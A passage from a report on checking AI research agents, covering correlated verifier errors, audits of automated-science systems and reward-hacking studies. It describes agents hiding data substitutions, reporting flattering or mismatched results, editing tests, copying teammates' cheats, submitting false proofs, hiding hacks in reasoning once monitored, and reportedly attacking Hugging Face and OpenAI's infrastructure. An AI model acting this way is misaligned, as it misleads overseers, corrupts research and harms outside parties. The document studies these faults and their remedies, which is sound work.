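of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured such correlations by having 15 open models judge the same true and false claims. When they read the models' verdicts from internal activity in a standard way, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table applies these values to ten steps with a 5% error rate, assuming that the agent fixes every error a checker catches.

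| Checking after each step | Errors that survive | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| One checker that misses 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Two, with independent misses | 4% | 98% |
| Two, correlation 0.26 | 8.2% | 96% |
| Two, correlation 0.36 | 9.8% | 95% |
| Two, with identical blind spots | 20% | 90% |

Each additional gate helps less, because the errors that remain are the ones most likely to pass. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this for any number of gates. If a share *p* of answers is correct at the start, the gates reject no correct answers, and a share *m<sub>k</sub>* of errors passes all *k* gates, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m<sub>k</sub>*). In Han's example, half of the answers start out correct and each gate misses 30% of errors. Five independent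 gates would raise the share to 99.8%, but with a correlation of 0.3 it reaches only 95.3%. If no gate can detect one particular error in twenty, the share stays below about 95% however many gates there are. These results come from a model with assumed values, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The 20% miss rate may underestimate how many errors an agent misses when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced each answer. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even in a fresh session. A test that uses planted errors can therefore overstate how well a checker will catch the errors its own model tends to make.

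This matters for scholar-skill because its panels run inside Claude Code, so the methodologist, the skeptic and the simulated journal reviewers are presumably all Claude with different instructions. Their checks can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker using the same model has a narrower task than the original agent and can look up a source or redo a calculation that agent skipped. But agreement among five Claude agents that the leave study is sound is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

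Using another company's model for some of the checks might help a little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. One review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gorbett and colleagues found hardly any benefit from mixing model families. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. The mixed pairs did slightly worse under another way of reading the verdicts. For a team choosing a second checker, the model's accuracy probably matters more than who made it.

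Evidence from outside the models is a better remedy, and Han recommends it along with changing the type of checker. A database lookup doesn't depend on Claude's sense of what a plausible reference looks like, and a clean rerun of the code will fail if a file is missing. The number of scholar-skill's 53 gate items that use outside evidence is therefore more informative than the total. No database lists everything else that changed in the states that passed family leave laws, so the best available check on that assumption is still a sociologist who knows those states.

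## Errors that a finished paper hides

A reader of the family leave study can question its main assumption because the paper names the states it compares. Other errors are not visible in the text. If an agent tries 20 models and reports the one that happened to score best, the paper gives an accurate score but doesn't mention the other 19 models.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for errors of this kind. Both can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper without human help. The AI Scientist v2 had already produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The study covers four faults: choosing an easy or unsuitable benchmark, data leakage, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

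### An invented task

A language model may do well on a well-known dataset because the answers were in its training data. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, in which the system has to build a model that predicts whether a hidden rule accepts or rejects a row of colored shapes. For example, the rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

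The data are split into three parts, as usual in machine learning. The model learns from the training data. Its developer uses the validation data to choose between versions, and should use the test data only once, to measure the finished model. Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they knew what a legitimate result would look like.

### Choosing an easy or unsuitable benchmark

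Suppose a team develops software to read doctors' handwriting but tests it on neatly printed digits. The team may report 99% accuracy, but that result is little evidence of how well the software reads prescriptions.

To test for this fault, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to pick four. The datasets had random five-letter names and appeared in a new order each time. The only clue to their difficulty was the best previous accuracy listed beside each name, which was higher for easier datasets. Each system planned 1,000 projects without carrying them out.

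Agent Laboratory picked datasets in 945 of its runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 attempts. The list was in random order, so this didn't favor easy datasets, but it means the system's choices hardly depended on which datasets suited the research question.

The AI Scientist v2 named datasets in only 350 of its 1,000 plans. When given the previous scores, it made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18.0% without them. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward easy datasets. The bias isn't clearly self-serving, because a high previous score is also harder to beat, and the system may have treated high scores as a sign of a good dataset. Either way, a reader of the paper would see the four datasets the system chose but not the 16 it passed over.

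### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when information from the test data influences how a model is built. For example, if some of a patient's X-rays are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can score well by recognizing the patient instead of the disease.

To detect this fault, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% reversed, a model that has learned the rule perfectly scores about 80%, because it disagrees with every reversed label. A score far above that suggests the model has seen the test labels.

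Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five, scoring 100% in three of them and 97.48% in another. In these runs it had replaced the full dataset with a small sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and in its logs it described one of the replacements as a way to work faster. Agent Laboratory did not mention the change in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either.

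Some of the scores above the limit were close enough to it to be luck. Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a limit of 70% on a subset of the data. On 500 items, for example, chance typically moves such a score by about two points. A score of 100% against a limit of 80% or 70% can't be luck. In a paper, it would look like a large improvement on the previous best result, although the two come from different data.

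### Misusing metrics

A paper about the literature screener that rejects every abstract could report its accuracy of 98% and leave out its sensitivity of zero. To find out whether the systems choose metrics in this way, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but could disagree. They invented shape-weighted accuracy,

SWA = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>*r*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>,

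where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the number of different shapes in row *i*, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model is right about that row and 0 if it is wrong. Color-weighted accuracy is the same with colors in place of shapes.

Suppose the first of three rows has 1 unique shape and 4 unique colors, the second has 2 of each, and the third has 4 unique shapes and 1 unique color. A model that gets only the third row wrong has an ordinary accuracy of 67%, a shape-weighted accuracy of 3/7, or 43%, and a color-weighted accuracy of 6/7, or 86%. An author who wanted to impress readers would report only the color-weighted accuracy.

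The researchers reversed 30% of the test labels for rows with all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more, or for rows with all four colors, which lowers color-weighted accuracy more. Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on their order in the instructions. When the shape-weighted metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the researchers had reversed labels to make it the less flattering one. When the color-weighted metric came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs.

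The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs, one of them in two runs, and neither in 16. In those 16 it substituted measures such as training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data and is a poor guide to how it performs on new data. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering metrics. The results look more like carelessness, but a reader who doesn't know the original instructions can't detect that either.

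### Selecting results after seeing the test scores

Test scores are partly luck, because a particular test may happen to contain items that are easy for the model. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* items, the typical size of this luck is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model with a true accuracy of 80% on a test of 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

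Suppose that an agent tests several models that are all equally good and reports the highest score. The expected score is then

*p* + *c*<sub>k</sub>√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *c*<sub>k</sub> depends on the number of models, *k*. It is 1.16 for five models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the expected result when every model's true accuracy is 80%.

| Models tested | Best score, 1,000 test items | Best score, 10,000 test items |
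|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| 20 | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |

None of the models is better than the others, and the winner would score 80% on average on new data. Picking the best model also makes false records more likely. If the previous best accuracy was just under 82%, any one of these models would beat it by luck about 6% of the time on 1,000 items, while the best of ten would do so about 46% of the time. These figures assume that the models' scores vary independently. Models tested on the same items tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a correlation of 0.5 between their scores would reduce the inflation in the winner's score by about 30%.

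In both systems, a language model with access to the test scores compares the attempts and chooses which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst, in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They reversed only the test scores, so that the best attempt on training and validation data became the worst on test data. A system that didn't use the test scores would still choose the same attempt. The table covers 200 choices in each condition.

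| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The clearest fault in the study is that, in almost half of its choices, The AI Scientist v2 picked the attempt with the worst training and validation scores because that attempt had the best test score.

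The experiment doesn't measure how much this habit inflates published results. Real attempts rarely have completely opposite validation and test rankings, so the 49% is not an error rate for ordinary projects. With five equally good models and the 10,000 test items used here, the inflation would be only about half a point. It would be much larger in a medical study with a few hundred patients, or in a project where an agent tries hundreds of variants on the same test data.

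### Detection with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could find these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. When a fault was too rare, they planted it. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code to include the test data in the training data, and altered the trace logs to match. A classifier based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace logs and generated code.

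| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, logs and code | Faults caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

The paper alone was almost useless, since guessing would be right half the time. For data leakage, this was almost inevitable if the researchers changed the code and logs but not the paper, because the paper then contained no evidence of the fault. The scores with logs and code are more informative, although faults planted by hand may be easier to spot than natural ones. The classifier received the logs and code together, so the table doesn't show which helped more. The published instructions for the last fault end with a question about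 data leakage, apparently a copying error, which may have lowered that score.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Across all four faults, the classifier caught 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a particular fault, it would flag 78 of those and 270 of the others, so more than three quarters of the flagged papers would not have the fault. An editor could use it to decide which papers to check more closely, but not to reject any.

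### Requiring logs and code

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete trace logs and code with every AI-generated paper, and that they audit both. They ask developers to test their own systems for the four faults, log every step, and release the logs and code with the papers.

Requiring logs will achieve little unless software does most of the reading, because people are unlikely to read them. In *RIDAR*, an audit of research agents, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) found a median of 185 tool calls per project and a maximum of 2,816. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how independent evaluators of The AI Scientist spent hours tracing its code and logs to work out what it had optimized, which took almost as much effort as doing the research.

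There is some evidence that software can find errors that a finished paper hides if it has the full research records. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a research agent's report and altered 25 of them to make them false. With the research agent's full records, an auditing agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. With the report alone, it scored 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging every claim.

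Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the records and an auditing agent to question, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, and the team was testing its own tool. But the first group's low score suggests that publishing code, which some journals already ask for, doesn't much help a reviewer who has only an hour.

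Even a good auditor needs well-organized records. Queen and colleagues tested their auditors on the logs of an ordinary coding agent. One falsified report omitted a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors that checked this report missed the omission because the evidence was spread over several experiments. For this reason, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that logs are necessary but not sufficient, and that agents should link each claim to the files that support it.

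Automated auditors can also raise far too many false alarms. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the classifier from the 2025 study to check whether 96 agent-written reports matched their code. It flagged all 28 projects with real inconsistencies, but also 66 of the 68 without any. The team's own system, ReAgent, caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier was not built for quite this task. An editor could work with ReAgent's results, though a person would still need to check every flag.

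### Audits of newer systems

The 2025 experiments used models that are now old, including OpenAI's o3-mini. Several 2026 audits covering newer models suggest that most of the faults persist.

In the most direct follow-up, *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) from Google ran The AI Scientist v2 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and compared the scores in its papers with the scores its code produced. The scores matched in only 5 of 12 papers. In four of the seven failures, the paper used a score from a different experiment. For instance, one submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39. One of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so some of these errors are mix-ups rather than the selection of favorable scores. The newer model didn't solve the problem because the part of the system that writes the paper still receives the results of every stage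 and can use the wrong one.

Meng and colleagues found a different error in a paper from another system, DeepScientist. The paper described a cost measure as if higher values were better, which made the worst result look like the best. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that writes the paper has no access to the code's logic, and the described method matched the code in only 3 of 15 papers. Google's own system, ScientistOne, checks each claim against its source before it finishes a paper. Its scores matched in all 12 papers, and its described methods matched the code in 14 of 15. Google designed both the audit and the winning system, and it had to rewrite much of The AI Scientist v2's instructions to fit the tasks, so the ranking may overstate ScientistOne's advantage. Still, the result is plausible, because a system that checks its claims against its records should make fewer false ones.

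*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 projects by eight combinations of models and software, including Claude Opus 4.8. In 78.1% of the projects the agent overstated its findings or concealed negative results, and in 68.1% it used a measure that didn't match the goal. An AI judge identified these faults. In a sample of 50 projects, about 85% of the faults it reported matched faults that human experts had found, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the faults are common.

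The most frequent fault in that audit, present in 82.5% of projects, was that the agent noticed a serious flaw in its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one project, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network. The neural network had hardly learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" in its review of its own paper, but the abstract still opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. A reader of the whole paper could have found this problem, but many people read only the abstract.

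The audit by Siow and colleagues covers 300 projects by six combinations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. It found at least one violation of research integrity in 299 projects, and an average of 13.2 per project. The long list of violations includes overstating a contribution and giving the wrong year for a reference, so the total is less alarming than it sounds. Some of the errors look convincing, however. In one project, an agent combined several image models and repeated its selection 40 times on resampled data to check that the choice was stable. According to the paper, the core models appeared in more than 90% of the repetitions. The log shows that one appeared in 95%, but two others appeared in only 62.5% and 55%. The agent had also added a fourth model afterwards without testing it.

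Leakage also persists. Siow and colleagues found that in 88% of the projects on one group of prediction tasks, the agent had let the test data shape its method or had exploited the scoring. They had deliberately left the test answers within the agents' reach, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. (The next section covers agents that cheat deliberately.) Shen and colleagues give a more cautious figure. They confirmed each problem by hand and found leakage in 7 of 96 projects, not counting another 92 that they couldn't check, mostly because data or model files were missing.

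Their audit also shows that rerunning the code doesn't catch every error. The reported numbers were reproducible in 33 of the 96 projects, but eight of those still had a fault, such as a report that misdescribed what the code did. If a model has trained on the test data, for example, running the same code again will produce the same inflated score.

A smaller study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), had more favorable results. Reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the two projects it describes, although 7 of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or search for a significant one. Agents working on parts of the projects misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught every case. Two projects can't outweigh several hundred, but they suggest that the faults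 are avoidable, at least when somebody has told the agent to look for them.

None of these audits repeats the test with 20 datasets, so it is unclear whether newer systems choose benchmarks any better.

### Whether people do any better

Human researchers commit all four faults too. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found data leakage in at least 294 papers from 17 disciplines. Leakage is easy to miss because the program runs normally. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) explains that the only signs may be indirect ones in the results, such as suspiciously good scores.

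The 2026 audits did not include human projects for comparison, so they don't show that agents are worse than people. If doctoral students recorded every experiment they abandoned and every metric they tried, an auditor with a list of 14 violations would probably find some of them in most dissertations.

Still, the same habit can do more damage in an agent. A student may have time to train five models for a paper, while an agent can train 100 in the same period. On a test of 1,000 items, that would raise the expected inflation from 1.5 points to 3.2. A fault in a popular system also affects everyone who uses it, including researchers who would never select results this way themselves.

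Such a fault is also easier to correct in agents than in people. The AI Scientist v2 could withhold the test scores from the model that chooses between attempts, and every later project would benefit, whereas human researchers must each learn this discipline. Agents also record what they tried, which people seldom do in full. A journal that received these records could check for discarded results, which has never been possible for most human papers.

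## Shortcuts and unauthorized actions that the result does not show

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to repair a script that converts weekly incomes to annual ones, and says the job is finished when all the tests pass. One test checks that a weekly income of 500 becomes 26,000, but the script returns 6,000 because it multiplies by 12 instead of 52. The agent can correct the multiplication, or it can edit the test to accept 6,000. Either way, the researcher sees the message "All tests passed". If the agent edited the test, every later analysis will use incomes less than a quarter of their true size.

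Editing the test is an example of reward hacking, which means passing a test or scoring well without doing the work that people intended. Agents can learn to do this in training. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored automatically, and training strengthens whatever the model did before a high score. If editing the test earns the same score as repairing the script, training strengthens both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as getting high rewards in training "without actually achieving the intended outcome".

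An agent that multiplied by 50 because it assumed people take two weeks of unpaid leave would have made an honest error. In its tests of hacking skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. Applying this standard doesn't require knowing what the agent intended. Under it, most of the four methodological faults described above wouldn't count as cheating unless somebody had told the agent not to commit them.

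A quality gate that catches 80% of honest errors may catch almost no reward hacks, because honest errors arise independently of the gate, while a reward hack is a way of passing it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School tested whether agents pick up this behavior from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, and preregistered the design and analysis of each one before running it.

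Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions prohibited changing or bypassing tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. An agent could cheat by, for example, writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

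When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their submitted code, in which a script labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Comparing the 94% with the 7% exaggerates the teammate's influence, because agents in teams also read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. A fairer comparison is between team records that differ only in whether they include one accepted cheat. Adding the cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. For gpt-4.1 the rate rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra started at 17% and reached 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported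 the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. The gpt-5.6-luna results in the table come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 96% |
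| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway.

Vaid offers two explanations. One is that the "accepted" label acts as permission. The other is that the cheat shows an agent how to write code that passes when no honest solution can. Both are probably partly right, since permission would explain the label's large effect and having a method to follow would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model. On a scale where 1 means that someone has told the model it may cheat, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabeled one 0.35, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably,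 so this result adds little support for the permission explanation.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks. In one experiment, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation, but with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. Starting a new agent for each subtask is therefore an easy precaution, at least against this kind of spread.

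The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw its six neighbors' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and it is hard to know how typical that problem is.

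### What this means for research divided among agents

The earlier formula for quality gates assumes that each step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened in previous steps. Vaid's results suggest that this assumption is wrong for cheating when agents can read each other's accepted work.

Suppose 20 agents each clean the survey data for one region, in two batches of ten, and the second batch can read the accepted scripts from the first. If each agent had an independent 4% chance of cheating, an average of 0.8 agents per project would cheat. If one accepted script from a cheating agent in the first batch raised the second batch's rate to 94%, the average would be about 3.8. But few projects would be near that average. In about two thirds of them, no agent in the first batch would cheat, and few if any in the second would. In the other third, nine or ten of the second batch's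 ten scripts would usually be bad. A laboratory that audited two or three projects could easily see only clean ones and conclude that its agents were reliable.

Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. For the income script, the researcher could hold back twenty respondents whose annual incomes somebody had calculated by hand. Warnings from honest agents can also help if they arrive early. In an experiment with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

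The rates in real research could be much lower than these. Every task in the experiments was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, whereas most research subtasks can be done honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are little evidence of how often one arises in a real lab. The study covers six models, but 80% of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna. Claude's perfect record may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

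A case at Google DeepMind is closer to real research, and one of the agents there started the cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. A library automatically stored every accepted proof, and agents that searched it for good techniques found false proofs that the checker had accepted. According to the technology site tbreak, the group genuinely solved 37 problems, then got false proofs accepted for the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, so almost half of the 71 accepted solutions were false. About 24% of the agents objected, for instance by auditing the false proofs and warning others, but they had no way to stop the checker from accepting them.

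Real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments, because nobody randomly assigns agents to see cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents probably found messages from other cheating agents only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced them less than it seems. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem and show that exposure can cause cheating. The DeepMind case adds evidence that false work can spread without anyone planting it.

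### Why reading the agent's reasoning is not enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can reveal shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that an ordinary language model was very effective at spotting reward hacking when it read the reasoning of a frontier model in training.

Problems arise when developers use what they find in a model's reasoning to train it. If a hack loses points when the reasoning admits it but not when the reasoning sounds innocent, training favors hacks with innocent-sounding reasoning. According to Vaid's summary of earlier work, once a monitor of the reasoning became part of the training score, models under strong pressure kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

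Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, the reasoning contained hacking-related terms 61% less often, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

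The model seems to have become much less explicit about hacking without hacking less, so anyone who monitored only the language of its reasoning would have reported a large improvement. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

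This was one run, and the signs of hacking in a solution are an imperfect measure. But in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change.

Leaving the reasoning out of the score reduces the problem but may not remove it. Vaid cites a study in which models learned to conceal reward hacking even though only their final actions were penalized. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of its motives (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that the company knows about this risk and designs its training to limit it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could get worse. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*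 (December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Researchers can still check the agent's reasoning for signs of shortcuts. A statement such as "I'll change the expected value" is good evidence that the agent took one, but the lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that it didn't. For the income script, comparing the test file before and after the session is a better check because it shows the edit regardless of what the agent wrote.

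### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Some unauthorized actions affect much more than one result. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond a test of their ability to exploit security flaws and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

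On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service used for training, which provides separate environments for running code, and later restored it with significant additional restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while research teams adapted their work. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until August 6, most of the reinforcement learning with Astra, the most capable of these models, was done to test the new safety and security measures.

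The pause didn't stop all research, and part of the work took longer to resume. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large training run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI had tightened the rules for Astra again on August 7 because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing assigned to Astra fell by a further 59%, but about 85% of that reduction went to other models.

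Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models could use tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could still be slow for agents that share their work, since the DeepMind group produced its 34 false solutions in 27 minutes.

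OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, with extremely hard or impossible tasks and a forbidden shortcut available. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about shortcuts that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI still monitors Astra, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

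## What checking costs, and what researchers stop learning

OpenAI can buy more computing power to monitor its agents, but researchers have limited time to check the agents' work. A researcher who delegates a task has to explain it, check the result and, if the result is wrong, often do the task again. Delegation saves time only if all of this takes less time than doing the task alone.

### When delegation saves time

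Let *T* be the time the researcher would need to do the task, *b* the time for briefing the agent, *c* the time for checking the result and *p* the agent's unaided success rate. If the check finds every failure, and the researcher then redoes the task from the beginning, delegation takes an average of

*b* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

of the researcher's time. This is less than *T* only if *p* is greater than (*b* + *c*)/*T*.

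Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while briefing the agent takes 15 minutes and checking its work takes 30. Delegating the task then saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. The table shows the researcher's average time in hours at three of OpenAI's success rates: 79% for monitoring training runs, 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks in general and 25% for writing serving code.

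| Success rate | Perfect check, full redo | Failed attempt saves half the redo | One failure in five passes the check and costs 20 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 46% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

If the check is perfect and every failed task is redone in full, delegating at a 25% success rate saves no time. The times are invented, but the assumptions about failure matter at least as much. A failed attempt is often partly useful, because the agent may have found the right files or written most of the script. OpenAI's rates also count a task as a failure if it succeeded only after someone intervened, even though the intervention may have taken just a minute. Assuming a full redo is therefore probably too pessimistic.

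The perfect check is too optimistic. If the check catches a share *g* of failures, and each missed failure costs *L* hours later, the average time becomes

*b* + *c* + (1 − *p*)(*gT* + (1 − *g*)*L*).

In the last column, *g* is 80% and *L* is 20 hours, perhaps because the researcher has built an analysis on badly cleaned data. Delegation at 46% then takes longer than doing the task alone, and 19% of the results the researcher accepts are wrong. This comparison is a little unfair to agents, since researchers also make mistakes they may not notice.

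The time needed for checking can determine whether delegating a task to an agent is worthwhile. The agent needs to succeed only about 9% of the time if an automatic test cuts checking to two minutes, but 58% of the time if the researcher has to spend an hour and a half reading every line of code.

Running more agents at once doesn't remove this limit, because each result still needs the researcher's attention. Suppose the researcher delegates every task, checks the results without error, and fully redoes the failures. They get 2.2 times as much done if agents succeed on 79% of tasks, but only about 1.3 times as much if agents succeed on 46%, however many agents are running. This fits Anthropic's finding that human code review has become a bottleneck.

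### Trials with software developers

The best evidence on whether AI saves time in practice comes from randomized trials with software developers, whose work overlaps with the coding part of research. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much AI helped them. The result applies to the tools available then and is now mainly of historical interest.

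In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) estimated in a February update that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

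METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

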